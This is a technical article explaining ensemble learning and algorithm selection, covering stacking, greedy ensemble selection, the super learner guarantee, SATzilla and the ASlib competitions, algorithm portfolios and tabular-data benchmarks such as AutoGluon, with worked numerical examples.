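Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, proposed learning the weights from data. In a typical version with 500 rows and five algorithms, the program cross-validates each algorithm in ten parts and keeps the held-out predictions, so every row has five predictions from models that were not trained on it. These predictions form a new table with 500 rows and five columns, and a combining algorithm learns from it how to predict the true answers. The program then retrains the five original algorithms on all 500 rows and passes their predictions for any new case to the combining algorithm. If the combining algorithm learned from predictions on the training rows instead of held-out ones, an overfitted tree would get all the weight even if it predicted new cases badly.

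Wolpert recommended some form of stacking for almost any real problem, but acknowledged that a single method would sometimes do better. One difficulty is that good models tend to make similar predictions. If two models' predictions are almost identical, one weight can rise and the other fall by the same large amount with hardly any effect on the fit to the data used to choose them. Breiman (1996), in *Stacked Regressions*, therefore required the weights to be non-negative when fitting them by least squares.

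Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2004), in *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*, build an ensemble one model at a time instead of fitting weights directly. They choose from a library of up to thousands of models, trained with many algorithms and settings. In each round the program tries adding each model in turn, measures the error of the enlarged average on validation data, and keeps the addition with the lowest error. In the now common version, a model can be added more than once, which raises its weight.

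This short run uses three models and three validation cases. Model A's errors (prediction minus truth) are +3, 0 and −1, B's are −3, +3 and 0, and C's are +4, 0 and −1. The table shows the ensemble's mean squared error after each possible addition.

| Round | Add A | Add B | Add C | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 6.00 | 5.67 | A |
| 2 | 3.33 | 0.83 | 4.42 | B |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.70 | 1.07 | A |
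| 4 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 1.40 | B |
| 5 | 0.72 | 1.25 | 0.81 | A |

After five rounds the list is A, B, A, B, A, so A has a weight of 60% and B 40%. B is the worst model on its own, but it enters in the second round because its error on the first case cancels A's. C never enters because it repeats A's errors. The ensemble's error rises slightly in round 4 before falling again, which is why programs usually run a fixed number of rounds, often 50, and return the best ensemble they found.

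### The super learner's guarantee

van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in *Super Learner*, give theoretical support for these methods. They begin with a program that simply chooses the algorithm with the lowest cross-validated error, and compare it with the oracle selector. Excess error here means squared error beyond that of the best possible predictor. Their inequality is

E[excess error of chosen] ≤ (1 + 2λ) × E[excess error of oracle] + 2C(λ) × (1 + ln K) ÷ (n × p)

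E is the average over possible training sets, K the number of candidates, n the number of rows and p the share of rows held out for validation. λ can be any positive number, but a small λ makes the constant C(λ) large. Choosing by cross-validation does almost as well as choosing with perfect knowledge, apart from a penalty that shrinks as the data grow. The penalty rises slowly with the number of candidates, since going from 10 to 1,000 raises 1 + ln K only from 3.3 to 7.9. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore advise including every sensible algorithm available.

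They then prove a similar result for stacking by treating each possible set of weights as a separate candidate. The candidates include giving all the weight to any one algorithm, so with enough data the combination should do about as well as the best algorithm or better.

Like the bound for choosing among 100 million candidates, the guarantee holds even if every candidate is poor, so it does not ensure that the combination is accurate. Both require the rows to come independently from one source, and the guarantee also requires the errors to have an upper limit. On small tables the penalty can be larger than any difference between the algorithms. The guarantee covers average performance over possible training sets, so a combination can still perform worse than its best member on a particular table.

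Van der Laan and colleagues tested how much stacking gains by using it to combine six algorithms on four simulated problems, each with 200 training rows. The errors below are relative to ordinary linear regression, which scores 1.

| Method | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive regression splines | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 0.39 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
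| Polynomial search | 0.22 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Stacked combination | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The other three algorithms were never the best. An oracle selector would have scored 0.02, 0.72, 0.17 and 0.43, so stacking tied with it on one problem and beat it on three, by a wide margin only on the last. The gains were smaller on real data, where stacking tied with the best single algorithm on 442 diabetes patients and lowered the error by 13% on 740 HIV samples. These tests are small and the algorithms date from 2007 or earlier, but they show that combining algorithms can beat an oracle selector.

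### When combining adds little

Suppose an ensemble has N members, each with a mean squared error of 100, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The mean squared error of their average is then 100 × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N). Ten members reduce it to 10 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 82 if the correlation is 0.8. With that correlation, even a thousand members reduce it only to just above 80. If a bank trains all its models on loans made during a boom, they may all underestimate defaults in a recession, whatever algorithms it used.

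Another danger is overfitting the weights to the validation data. Purucker and Beel (2023), in *CMA-ES for Post Hoc Ensembling in AutoML*, compared greedy selection with a search that could set any weights, including negative ones. Both methods combined the same models, trained by the automated machine-learning system AutoGluon, on 71 classification datasets. The methods were scored by ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases. On two-class problems, the search was almost always best on the validation data, with an average rank of 1.02 out of three methods. Its rank worsened to 1.83 on the test data, where greedy selection overtook it. On problems with more classes, its rank went from 1.42 to 2.12, and there greedy selection's lead on the test data was statistically significant.

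But the outcome depended on the measure. By balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across classes, the free search beat greedy selection on test data too. Choosing the single best model came last by either measure. Purucker and Beel fixed the free search's ROC AUC result by forcing its weights to be positive, add up to one and take only rounded values, constraints that greedy selection meets automatically.

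Small validation sets make overfitting worse. The experiments in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) used 200 validation examples, so a single example moved accuracy by half a percentage point and could decide which models were selected. Because several ensembles also tied exactly, the researchers switched to cross-entropy, a finer measure, and drew a random sample of the validation data in each round of selection. *Regularized Neural Ensemblers* (2024) uses a more flexible method, a neural network that sets different model weights for each case, and randomly drops some of the models during training to reduce overfitting. Forecasters often use equal weights, which can't overfit because they aren't fitted to data.

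Ensembles may also gain little when the target has no noise. Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, generated tables from 316 equations, most from physics or adapted from physical laws. They ran six conventional learning algorithms with 25 random settings each, then used greedy selection to combine the 25 versions of each algorithm. This measurably improved only one algorithm, a neural network called RealMLP. For four others, including gradient-boosted trees, the median change was indistinguishable from zero, and the selection usually returned the best single version. Results after 200 rounds of selection were the same as after 25, to four decimal places.

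Tenachi and colleagues think this is because the data follow exact laws. In noisy data, each version of a flexible algorithm picks up different chance patterns, and averaging removes some of them. Without noise, the versions settle on nearly the same function and share whatever errors remain. They suggest that RealMLP gained because its settings vary so widely that its versions did differ.

This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate it. Two of its three noise settings added random errors of 1% or 10% to the targets. It also combined only versions of the same algorithm, so it does not show what happens when one averages different algorithms, such as boosted trees and a neural network. Krogh and Vedelsby's square wave had no noise either, yet their networks disagreed, and choosing the weights carefully lowered the error convincingly. Wolpert also assumed mostly noiseless data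 when he proposed stacking. Different algorithms can fit the same noiseless data and still disagree between the training points. The lack of noise probably makes it pointless to average near-copies of one algorithm, but may matter less for a mixed collection. TabArena cannot settle the question because Erickson and colleagues excluded tables generated by deterministic functions.

### The cost of prediction, and distillation

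An ensemble needs more computing for each prediction because every member has to run. If greedy selection chooses five models and each is itself an average over eight cross-validation folds, one prediction takes 40 model runs, and all 40 models have to be kept in memory. Greedy selection needs less computing and memory than ordinary stacking because, as *Q(D)O-ES* (2023) notes, a model with zero weight can be deleted, whereas stacking usually gives every model some weight. An ensemble doesn't always need more computing than a single model, though. Wood and colleagues cite work in which a diverse group of networks matched a single large network with less.

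Distillation can keep much of an ensemble's accuracy without running all of its models for every new prediction. The ensemble makes predictions for a large number of inputs, and a single model, known as the student, trains on those predictions in place of the true answers. Once the student is accurate enough, it can replace the ensemble. The inputs don't need labels, so there can be many more of them than in the original training data.

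The ensemble's predictions can also be better training data than real outcomes. Suppose an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying. The bank's records will show 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not, and the squared distance between that outcome and 0.7 averages 0.21. If the ensemble predicts 0.65, the squared distance is only 0.0025. The student therefore gets a much less noisy target for each case, and can often do better than the same model trained directly on the records.

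But the student also learns the ensemble's errors, including those that all its members share. If it is too small or too rigid to represent the ensemble's rule, it loses some of the accuracy, and it will be unreliable on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Its single prediction also doesn't show where the members disagreed, which can be a sign that a case is difficult.

Distillation turns a collection of models into one model, but that model isn't a general learner, because the student can only predict loan repayments. For a new dataset, someone has to train the whole collection again, combine its members and distil the result, so distillation reduces total computation only if the student makes enough predictions to offset that work.

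## How does a program learn which algorithm to use?

An algorithm selector saves the computation of running a whole ensemble, but only if it can predict which members of its portfolio will do well on a problem it hasn't seen. The computer scientist John Rice gave this task its standard form in 1976. In *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems*, Decker (2025) defines it using a set of problems, a portfolio of algorithms, and a performance measure p(i, a), which gives the score of algorithm a on problem i. The goal is to find a mapping S from problems to algorithms that makes p(i, S(i)) as good as possible on new problems.

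The survey *Algorithm Selection for Search* shows feature computation as a separate step in Rice's model, between the problem and the choice of algorithm. The selector receives only these features, so it always chooses the same algorithm for two problems whose features are identical. Suppose this is true of datasets 1 and 3 in the table of error rates from the first section. A has errors of 10 and 30 on them, B has 20 and 25, and C has 30 and 12. The best single choice for the pair is A, with a mean error of 20, although choosing separately would give 11. Even with perfect choices on datasets 2 and 4, the selector's overall mean is 17.5, the same as that of the imperfect selector in the table. More training data would not help, because the features don't distinguish dataset 1 from dataset 3.

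Selectors learn which algorithm to use for which problem from records of past runs, and Lindauer and colleagues describe several designs. One predicts each algorithm's performance and picks the one with the best prediction. Another groups similar past problems and records which algorithm did best in each group. A third predicts the winner for each pair of algorithms and picks the one with the most predicted wins. Predicting performance has an advantage over predicting only the winner's name, because ordinary classifiers treat every wrong choice as equally bad, however much time it wastes.

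### SATzilla, step by step

The best-known selector works on propositional satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is to decide whether true-or-false variables can take values that make a formula true. For example, "(a or not b) and (b or c) and (not a or not c)" is satisfiable because it is true when a and b are true and c is false. Each bracket is a clause. Engineers translate problems in scheduling, planning and checking hardware designs into much larger formulas of this kind. Some SAT solvers explore a tree of partial assignments and can prove that no solution exists. Others, called local search solvers, start from a complete assignment and keep flipping variables. They can find solutions quickly but can't prove that there are none.

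SAT solvers do well on different kinds of formulas. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) compared seven solvers on formulas that at least one of them could solve within 20 minutes. Kcnfs06 solved 81% of the randomly generated formulas but only 13% of the industrial ones, while Eureka solved 40% of the random ones and 84% of the industrial ones. March_dl04 solved the most overall, at 73%.

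Xu and colleagues collected 4,811 formulas from earlier competitions, ran all seven solvers on them, and discarded the roughly 32% that none could solve. For each remaining formula they computed 48 features. Some are counts, such as the number of variables and clauses. Others measure how evenly the variables are spread over the clauses, or come from running a tree search and a local search for about a second each and recording their progress. The time spent computing features counts towards SATzilla's running time, so they left out slow ones and stopped the computation after 60 seconds.

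They then trained a model for each solver that predicts the logarithm of its running time. The logarithm matters because one formula may take milliseconds and another of the same size may take weeks. The method, ridge regression, finds the weights w from

w = (ΦᵀΦ + δI)⁻¹ Φᵀy

where Φ is a table with one row of feature values per training formula, y is the list of log running times, I is the identity matrix, and δ is a small constant (0.001) that discourages extreme weights. For a new formula with features φ, the predicted log running time is the weighted sum wᵀφ. The features in Φ include products of pairs of the original ones, so the effect of having many clauses can depend on the number of variables. A greedy procedure adds features one at a time and keeps those that most reduce the cross-validated error.

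Many training runs hit the 1,200-second time limit, so their true running times are unknown. A model trained as if those runs had finished at 1,200 seconds would underestimate how hard the formulas are. SATzilla starts with that assumption, trains a model, and uses it to estimate how long each unfinished run would have taken, given that it took more than 1,200 seconds. It then retrains on the estimates and repeats until they stop changing.

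Running times are also easier to predict if one knows whether the formula has a solution. This isn't known in advance, so SATzilla trains one model on satisfiable formulas and another on unsatisfiable ones, then weights their predictions by its estimate of how likely the formula is to be satisfiable. If the models predict 10 seconds and 1,000 seconds with weights of 70% and 30%, the combined prediction is about 40 seconds, because SATzilla averages the logarithms of the times.

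When a new formula arrives, SATzilla first runs two presolvers for a few seconds. In the version for random formulas, March_dl04 ran for 5 seconds and solved 47.8% of them. The local search solver SAPS then ran for 2 seconds and solved 28.8% of the rest, bringing the total to about 63%. Xu and colleagues chose SAPS because its running times were almost uncorrelated with March_dl04's. If neither presolver succeeds, SATzilla computes the formula's features, uses them to predict each solver's running time, and runs the solver it predicts will be fastest. If that solver crashes, it runs the next fastest. If the features take too long to compute, it runs a backup solver chosen in advance.

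Xu and colleagues also tested every subset of the seven solvers and kept the one that did best on validation data. For random formulas, this left only three solvers. Adding a solver never hurts an oracle selector, but a real selector may mistakenly choose the new solver over one that would have worked.

### SATzilla's record

SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze in the 2007 SAT Competition. The *SATzilla2012 Solver Description* (2012) lists further gold medals in the random, crafted and application categories in 2009. In 2011 its developers entered a separate analysis track instead of the main contest, to avoid discouraging new work on solvers. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla Results from the Data Analysis Track of the 2011 SAT Competition*, built portfolios from that year's solvers and tested them by cross-validation. The portfolios closed 27.7% of the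 gap between the gold medallist and the oracle on application formulas, 53.2% on crafted ones and 90.1% on random ones. These figures slightly overstate SATzilla's advantage, because it had access to solvers that the medal winners, some of which were portfolios themselves, did not.

The same analysis measured each solver's contribution by removing it and rebuilding the portfolio. On application formulas, no removal lowered performance by more than 1.6 percentage points, because other solvers could take the removed solver's place. On crafted formulas, removing a solver called Sol lowered performance by 8.1 points, more than twice as much as removing Glucose 2, the gold medallist on application formulas.

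The SAT Challenge's *Results* (2012) allow a direct comparison between selection and single solvers, with 600 formulas in each track.

| Track | Best single solver entered | SATzilla | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 475 | 531 | 568 |
| Hard combinatorial | 367 | 476 | 529 |
| Random | 423 | 321 | 558 |

In the first two tracks, SATzilla closed 60% and 67% of the gap to the oracle, measured by formulas solved. An older solver that ran only for reference solved 488 formulas on the application track, and using it as the baseline would reduce the first figure to 54%. Learning to choose a solver also did much better than running several at once. In a track for portfolios, SATzilla solved 433 formulas, while ppfolio, which runs a fixed set of solvers side by side, solved 370.

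SATzilla lost the random track to CCASat, a local search solver entered that year, though it did slightly better than the 2011 winner, which solved 303 instances. The loss probably reflects a general weakness of selectors. SATzilla could choose only among the 31 solvers its makers had collected, and a large improvement in one new solver helped more than choosing well among the old ones.

### The selection competitions

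After SATzilla, researchers in many fields built selectors, but these were hard to compare because each used its own data. The benchmark library ASlib solved this by storing results in a common format. An ASlib scenario contains the score of every algorithm on every problem, the features of each problem, the time needed to compute them, and a division into training and test problems. Anyone can test a selector by looking up these results, without running a solver.

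Lindauer and colleagues used ASlib for competitions in 2015 and 2017. In 2015, eight entries from four research groups competed on 13 scenarios, all concerned with running time. The winner, a descendant of SATzilla, closed 63% of the gap on average, and the last-placed entry closed 52%. None of the differences between entries were statistically significant. A simple, untuned selector built with an off-the-shelf toolkit closed 60%, which would have put it fourth. Giving one entry four times as long to train raised its result only from 61% to 62.5%.

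The 2017 competition had 11 scenarios, 8 of them new to the entrants. The winner, ASAP.v2, closed 62% of the gap, so there was little sign of progress, although the problems were more varied. The entries differed more than in the earlier competition. The SATzilla team's best entry closed only 7% (43% after a correction), and the two weakest entries did worse than the single best algorithm by more than the whole gap.

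The table shows the best entry's results on some of the scenarios. The oracle's advantage is the single best algorithm's score divided by the oracle's, or the inverse where a higher score is better.

| Scenario | Algorithms | Problems | Oracle's advantage | Best closed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT11-RAND (random formulas) | 9 | 600 | 66 | 96% |
| PROTEUS-2014 (constraint problems) | 22 | 4,021 | 413 | 95% |
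| QBF-2016 (quantified formulas) | 24 | 825 | 265 | 85% |
| SAT03-16_INDU (industrial formulas) | 10 | 2,000 | 13 | 35% |
| SAT12-RAND (random formulas) | 31 | 1,167 | 12 | 23% |
| OPENML-WEKA-2017 (machine learning) | 30 | 105 | 1.02 | 22% |
| SAT11-INDU (industrial formulas) | 18 | 300 | 22 | 13% |

The competitions counted an unsolved problem as ten times the time limit, so the large advantages do not mean that an oracle solves a typical problem hundreds of times faster. Suppose a solver takes 100 seconds on 95% of problems and runs into a 5,000-second limit on the rest. Its average score is 2,595 seconds. An oracle that solves everything in 100 seconds is 26 times better, mostly because it avoids the 5% of failures.

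Selection worked poorly on some scenarios, for different reasons. In SAT12-RAND most of the good solvers make random choices, and the data contain only one run of each. Suppose two identical solvers each take 10 seconds or 1,000 seconds with equal probability. Each averages 505 seconds, but an oracle that picks the faster recorded run averages about 258. No selector could achieve any of that improvement on new runs, because the recorded times don't predict which solver will be faster next time. Lindauer and colleagues advise against using SAT12-RAND. On SAT11-INDU the formulas were so hard that solvers needed most of the time limit, so entries that divided the time between several solvers wasted it.

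OPENML-WEKA-2017 is the scenario closest to everyday machine learning. The task is to choose which of 30 learning algorithms will predict best on a new dataset, given 103 features of that dataset. Six of the eight entries closed 5% of the gap or less, or did worse than always using the single best algorithm. The organisers then tested a simple selector of their own on 100 random divisions of the data. It closed no more than 10% of the gap on half of them and did worse than the single best algorithm on 18%. Even the oracle would have improved on the single best algorithm by only about 2%.

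Luck also affected the rankings. In 2015 the organisers averaged results over ten splits of each scenario into training and test problems, but in 2017 they used only one split. ASAP.v2 closed almost 98% of the gap on a scenario with only 100 constraint problems, but when the organisers reran it with 1,500 random seeds, fewer than one run in 200 did as well. With its median result on that scenario, it would have finished third.

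No entry was best on every scenario. The 2015 winner had an average rank of 1.4 on SAT scenarios and 6.5 out of 8 on the others. In 2017 the winner closed 62% of the gap, while an oracle choosing the best entry for each scenario would have closed 71%, so choosing a selector had itself become an algorithm selection problem.

Selectors have nevertheless won contests in answer set programming, constraint solving and automated planning, according to Lindauer and colleagues. However, the field that made selection famous moved away from it.

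### Portfolios in the age of Kissat

The organisers of the SAT Competition banned portfolio solvers for some years to direct attention back to the solvers themselves, then later readmitted them in a special track. The competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* now exclude "pure portfolios" that combine solvers by different groups, and exempt only the cloud track from the limits on combining solvers.

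The leading solvers in the main track have since become closely related. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* (2024) reports that its solver Kissat won all three gold medals in 2024, ahead of solvers descended from Kissat's earlier versions. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kissat variants took the top three places in 2025, solving 327, 321 and 317 of the 400 formulas.

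Kissat's success doesn't show that selection has stopped helping, because the rules exclude the systems that would test this. The 2025 results do give a minimum for what an oracle could add. The overall winner solved 173 satisfiable and 154 unsatisfiable formulas, while another solver, CaDiCaL, solved 161 unsatisfiable ones. Using the winner on satisfiable formulas and CaDiCaL on unsatisfiable ones would solve 334, a gain of 2%. A full oracle would probably do better, but the organisers' slides don't give its total for this track. Some of the choosing now also happens inside the solvers. The 2025 winner is called AE-Kissat-MAB, and MAB usually stands for "multi-armed bandit", a way of learning by trial which of several options works best.

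*Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the research group SAtRes, reports the results of the 2026 competition, held in Lisbon in July. The winner of the main track combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that detects symmetries in a formula so that the solver doesn't examine equivalent cases again. This combination solved 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. On 32 processor cores, the group's own system, Mallob, solved 300 within 1,000 seconds each, and the runner-up solved 282. On 800 cores, where it had no qualified competitor, Mallob solved 301 within 200 seconds each.

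Mallob runs a collection of solvers at once, and they share what they learn about the formula as they run. Most are copies of Kissat that differ in little more than their random choices. A selector would gain nothing from choosing among them, because the copies have the same strengths. Running copies in parallel also takes far more computing. The 32-core runs could use 32,000 core-seconds per formula, compared with 5,000 in the main track, and solved 9% more formulas.

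Competitions in other fields still allow mixed portfolios. The MiniZinc constraint-solving challenge has an open class for them (MiniZinc, 2026), which a selector called sunny-cp won every year from 2015 to 2017.

### Building a portfolio greedily

Before a selector can choose an algorithm, someone has to decide which ones to keep. The usual method is greedy. It starts with the single best algorithm and repeatedly adds whichever one most improves the oracle's average over past problems. With algorithms A, B and C from the first section, it starts with A, which has a mean error of 20.

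| Portfolio | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 16.25 |
| A and C | 10 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 15.5 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 13 |

The second step adds C, although B is better on its own (21 against 24), because C does well on the dataset where A fails badly. This resembles the greedy ensemble selection described in the previous section, except that ensemble selection picks models whose errors cancel when averaged on one dataset, while portfolio construction picks algorithms that perform best on different problems.

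The greedy method can miss the best combination. Suppose algorithm D has an error of 15 on each of two datasets, E has errors of 5 and 30, and F has errors of 30 and 5. D has the lowest average error, so the greedy method starts with D and then adds E or F, for a mean error of 10. E and F together would give 5. However, a given algorithm helps less when added to a larger portfolio, and for any measure with this property, a classic theorem guarantees that the greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement for a portfolio of that size. Here, measured from a starting error of 30, the greedy pair achieves an improvement of 20 out of a possible 25.

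Automated machine-learning systems use the same ideas to decide what to try first on a new dataset. Like Auto-WEKA, Auto-sklearn searches over learning algorithms and their settings together, using the results so far to pick the next candidate. To avoid wasting its first trials on random choices, Auto-sklearn computes features of the new dataset and starts with the settings that worked best on the most similar past datasets. Researchers call this a warm start. Lindauer and colleagues credit the system with winning two automated machine-learning challenges, though those wins don't show how much the warm start contributed.

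A later version of Auto-sklearn stopped using dataset features and began every search with the same greedily built portfolio. The OPENML-WEKA result makes this change easy to understand. If a dataset's features are poor predictors of which algorithm will do best, a varied list that works for most datasets is a safer start than a guess based on similar datasets, and it needs no computation for a new dataset.

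TabRepo extends the approach by storing the predictions of many models on many past datasets, so its users can work out, without training anything, how any ensemble of those models would have scored. They use these scores to build a zero-shot portfolio, a list of algorithms and settings fixed before anyone sees the new table. The user then trains the models on the list in order until time runs out and combines them with greedy ensemble selection, which uses the new data to set each model's weight.

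### Splitting a budget between algorithms

When algorithms make random choices, running several briefly can be better than running the best one for a long time. Researchers have recently measured this in black-box optimisation, where a program looks for the lowest value of a function by trying inputs and seeing the results, as when an engineer tests car designs in a simulator. The limit is usually on the number of trials.

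Suppose one algorithm reaches a target with probability 0.5 if it gets the whole budget. Two others reach it with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 if each gets half. If they run independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7), or 58%. In general, a portfolio's chance of success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Dinu, Vermetten and Doerr (2026), in *How Sequential Algorithm Portfolios can Benefit Black Box Optimization*, average this quantity over many functions and targets, and build portfolios greedily by adding one algorithm and its share of the budget at a time. More budget never lowers the score, so a plain greedy method would give the whole budget to one algorithm in its first step. They therefore subtract a penalty of 0.1 × (b/T)², where b is the share offered and T is the total budget. The penalty is 0.1 for the full budget and 0.025 for half of it.

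One study took an archive of 234 algorithms and kept 20 that did best on at least one of 24 standard test functions. With a budget of 10,000 trials, the best single algorithm scored 0.62, while a portfolio that divided the budget among algorithms scored 0.71. That is a gain of more than 14%, or about 16% when only the hardest target counted. The portfolio gave the largest share of the budget to one strong all-round algorithm and smaller shares to three specialists. Even with a single algorithm on a single function, several shorter runs often beat one long run, because a long run can get stuck. But dividing the budget equally between repeated runs was worse on average than dividing it greedily.

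This study analysed past data, and it built and scored the portfolio on the same 24 functions. In the second study, *Similarity-based Portfolio Construction for Black-box Optimization*, Dinu, Vermetten and Doerr (2026) tested on new functions. For each of three problem sizes, they generated 1,000 functions, using 900 for training and 100 for testing. There were four algorithms to choose from. The table gives the average improvement over the single best algorithm.

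| Method | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Choose one algorithm from features | −0.3% |
| Oracle choosing one algorithm | 4.6% |
| Same portfolio for every function | 15.7% |
| Portfolio adjusted to similar functions | 15.8% |
| Oracle choosing a portfolio | 20.4% |

The fixed portfolio gained more than three times as much as an oracle that picks one algorithm, which runs its choice only once and so can't benefit from spreading the risk. Selecting an algorithm from features gained nothing. Adjusting the portfolio to the ten most similar training functions added 0.1 points, which is negligible given that the gains had a standard deviation of 22 points across functions.

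Dinu and colleagues then replaced the features with the algorithms' true results on each function, which gave the selector an unrealistic advantage. Choosing one algorithm now gained 4.35%, close to the oracle, and the adjusted portfolio gained 16.7%. So the selection method was sound and the features were the weakness, but better features would have gained only about one percentage point over the fixed portfolio.

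These results depend on which algorithms are in the collection. There was little to gain from selection with only four algorithms, one of which was strong almost everywhere. In the first study, which used 20 varied algorithms, the best algorithm for each function still beat the fixed portfolio on average. Knowing which problem one is facing matters more when the algorithms' strengths differ more.

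### Why selectors fall short

Uninformative features have also been a problem outside optimisation. In *Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems via Meta-Learning on Algorithm Characteristics*, Decker and Beel (2025) tried to choose the best of nine recommendation algorithms for each user of services such as film and music sites. They scored the recommendations from 0 to 1 by how many relevant items appeared in the top ten and how high they ranked. Averaged over six datasets, the single best algorithm scored 0.131, and an oracle that always picked the best algorithm for each user scored 0.282. A selector that used 15 features of each user scored 0.135. Adding features of the algorithms, computed from their source code, raised the selector's score to 0.147, which closed 10.5% of the gap between the single best algorithm and the oracle. However, the selector still did worse than the single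 best algorithm on two datasets.

Nearly all the benefit of the added features came from the smallest dataset, which had 59 users. On the other five, the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Decker's later study, with five datasets and a richer set of algorithm features, found no overall benefit from the algorithm features, as the selector scored 0.143 with them and 0.144 without. Both versions beat the single best algorithm, which scored 0.128, so the user features helped a little. The oracle's lead may also be partly due to chance, as in SAT12-RAND. Some users had as few as ten recorded interactions, which leaves about two to test on, and one of the nine algorithms will often get those right by chance.

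Better features may take too long to compute. On industrial SAT formulas, according to Lindauer and colleagues, some features can take more than half the total time allowed. A selector then has to be very good to make up for the lost time.

A selector also depends on new problems resembling those it was trained on. In a 2012 competition, SATzilla's makers entered one version trained on all kinds of formula and others trained for each track. The version trained for application formulas solved 531 of them, compared with 515 for the general version, so even the mix of training problems matters. Larger shifts can occur in practice, when a company changes its products or a better algorithm appears. In their second study, Dinu and colleagues drew the training and test functions from the same generator and left the effect of such shifts to future work.

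A larger portfolio is more likely to contain a suitable algorithm, but Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik proved that selectors with large enough portfolios inevitably overfit, even if the selector is extremely simple. Suppose a selector sorts problems into groups and picks the algorithm that did best on the past problems in each group. Suppose also that all the algorithms are equally good, and that their average errors within a group differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The best of 10 algorithms will look about 7 points better than average, and the best of 1,000 about 15 points better, but neither will have any advantage on new problems.

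The penalty in the earlier guarantee for cross-validation grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but a selector has many more candidates. With 10 algorithms and 20 groups of problems, there are 10²⁰ ways to assign algorithms to groups. The natural logarithm of that number is 46, compared with 2.3 for choosing one algorithm for everything, so the selector needs about 20 times as many past problems for a similar guarantee. SATzilla had thousands of formulas to learn from, but the machine-learning scenario in the 2017 competition had only 105 datasets, and adding another example means training every algorithm in the portfolio on a new dataset.

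## Do combinations beat the best single algorithm on ordinary tables?

Researchers have studied this question most thoroughly on tables of customers, patients and loans. Organisations keep many of their records in tables, hundreds of tables are public, and a simple model of a small one trains in seconds, so researchers can compare many algorithms on many problems. Tables also suit a wider range of algorithms than photographs do. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels in a photograph belong together, but a loan table mixes ages, incomes and postcodes, and the order of its columns has no meaning. No single assumption about columns fits every table, so trees, neural networks and older methods all remain competitive.

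### 179 classifiers on 121 datasets

Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014), in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, ran 179 classification programs on 121 datasets, nearly all from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. A random forest ranked first, with an average accuracy of 82.0%. Choosing the most accurate program for each dataset in hindsight would have averaged 86.9%. The random forest was the outright best on only 12 datasets, but it reached more than 90% of the top accuracy on 102 of them.

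Much of the 4.9-point gap is probably luck, so it likely overstates what selection could gain. About a third of the datasets have fewer than 300 rows, and one has ten. On a table of 100 rows, a program with a true accuracy of 82% will typically score about four points too high or too low by chance, and the oracle's score is the highest of 179 such scores.

*Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* (Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey, 2016) found faults in the 2014 study's procedure. For most datasets, the study chose each program's settings by its accuracy on a random half of the rows, then measured the final accuracy on all of them, so half of the test cases had already influenced the settings. On the ten-row dataset, the four test sets left out six rows and counted two others three times each.

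The study also averaged each program's accuracy over only the datasets on which it ran without errors, so the programs were tested on slightly different collections. Wainberg and colleagues compared the top eight programs on the datasets that all eight had completed. A neural network came first with 81.84%, and the best random forest had 81.78%. This comparison removed the effect of failed runs but not of the reused test cases. The support vector machine is an older method that separates two classes by the widest margin. The 2014 winner beat the best one on 56 datasets and lost on 55, with an average difference of 0.007 percentage points.

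The dispute is now mainly of historical interest, because the 2014 study did not include XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost, which later became the standard packages for gradient-boosted trees. The study also provides little evidence about combining different algorithms. Its stacking program scored 49.3%, almost the same as always predicting the most common class, probably because the default settings gave it nothing useful to combine. The tie at the top still matters here, because when very different algorithms have similar averages, a combination of them could do better.

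### How AutoGluon builds a combination

AutoGluon, an open-source package from Amazon, builds such a combination automatically. In *AutoGluon-Tabular*, Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020) argue that systems like Auto-WEKA waste much of their time searching for the best algorithm and settings. AutoGluon instead trains a short, fixed list of models with preset settings. The original list had random forests, a more heavily randomised variant, two kinds of boosted trees, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour method. AutoGluon trains the more reliable models early so that it has something to return if time runs out.

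Suppose a table has 1,000 loans and 20 columns. AutoGluon might split the rows into eight parts and train eight copies of each of the six models, leaving out a different part each time. Every loan then has six predictions, all from copies that did not train on it. AutoGluon adds these predictions to the table as new columns, making 26, and trains the same six kinds of model on the wider table, again in eight copies each, for a total of 96 models. This is stacking, except that the second layer also gets the original columns. Greedy ensemble selection then weights the second layer's predictions.

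If time remains, AutoGluon repeats the eight-part split with different random parts and averages the results. This protects against a form of overfitting. Neural networks and boosted trees often stop training when the error on the left-out part stops falling, which makes their predictions for that part slightly better than they would be on new data. The second layer would then rely on those models too much.

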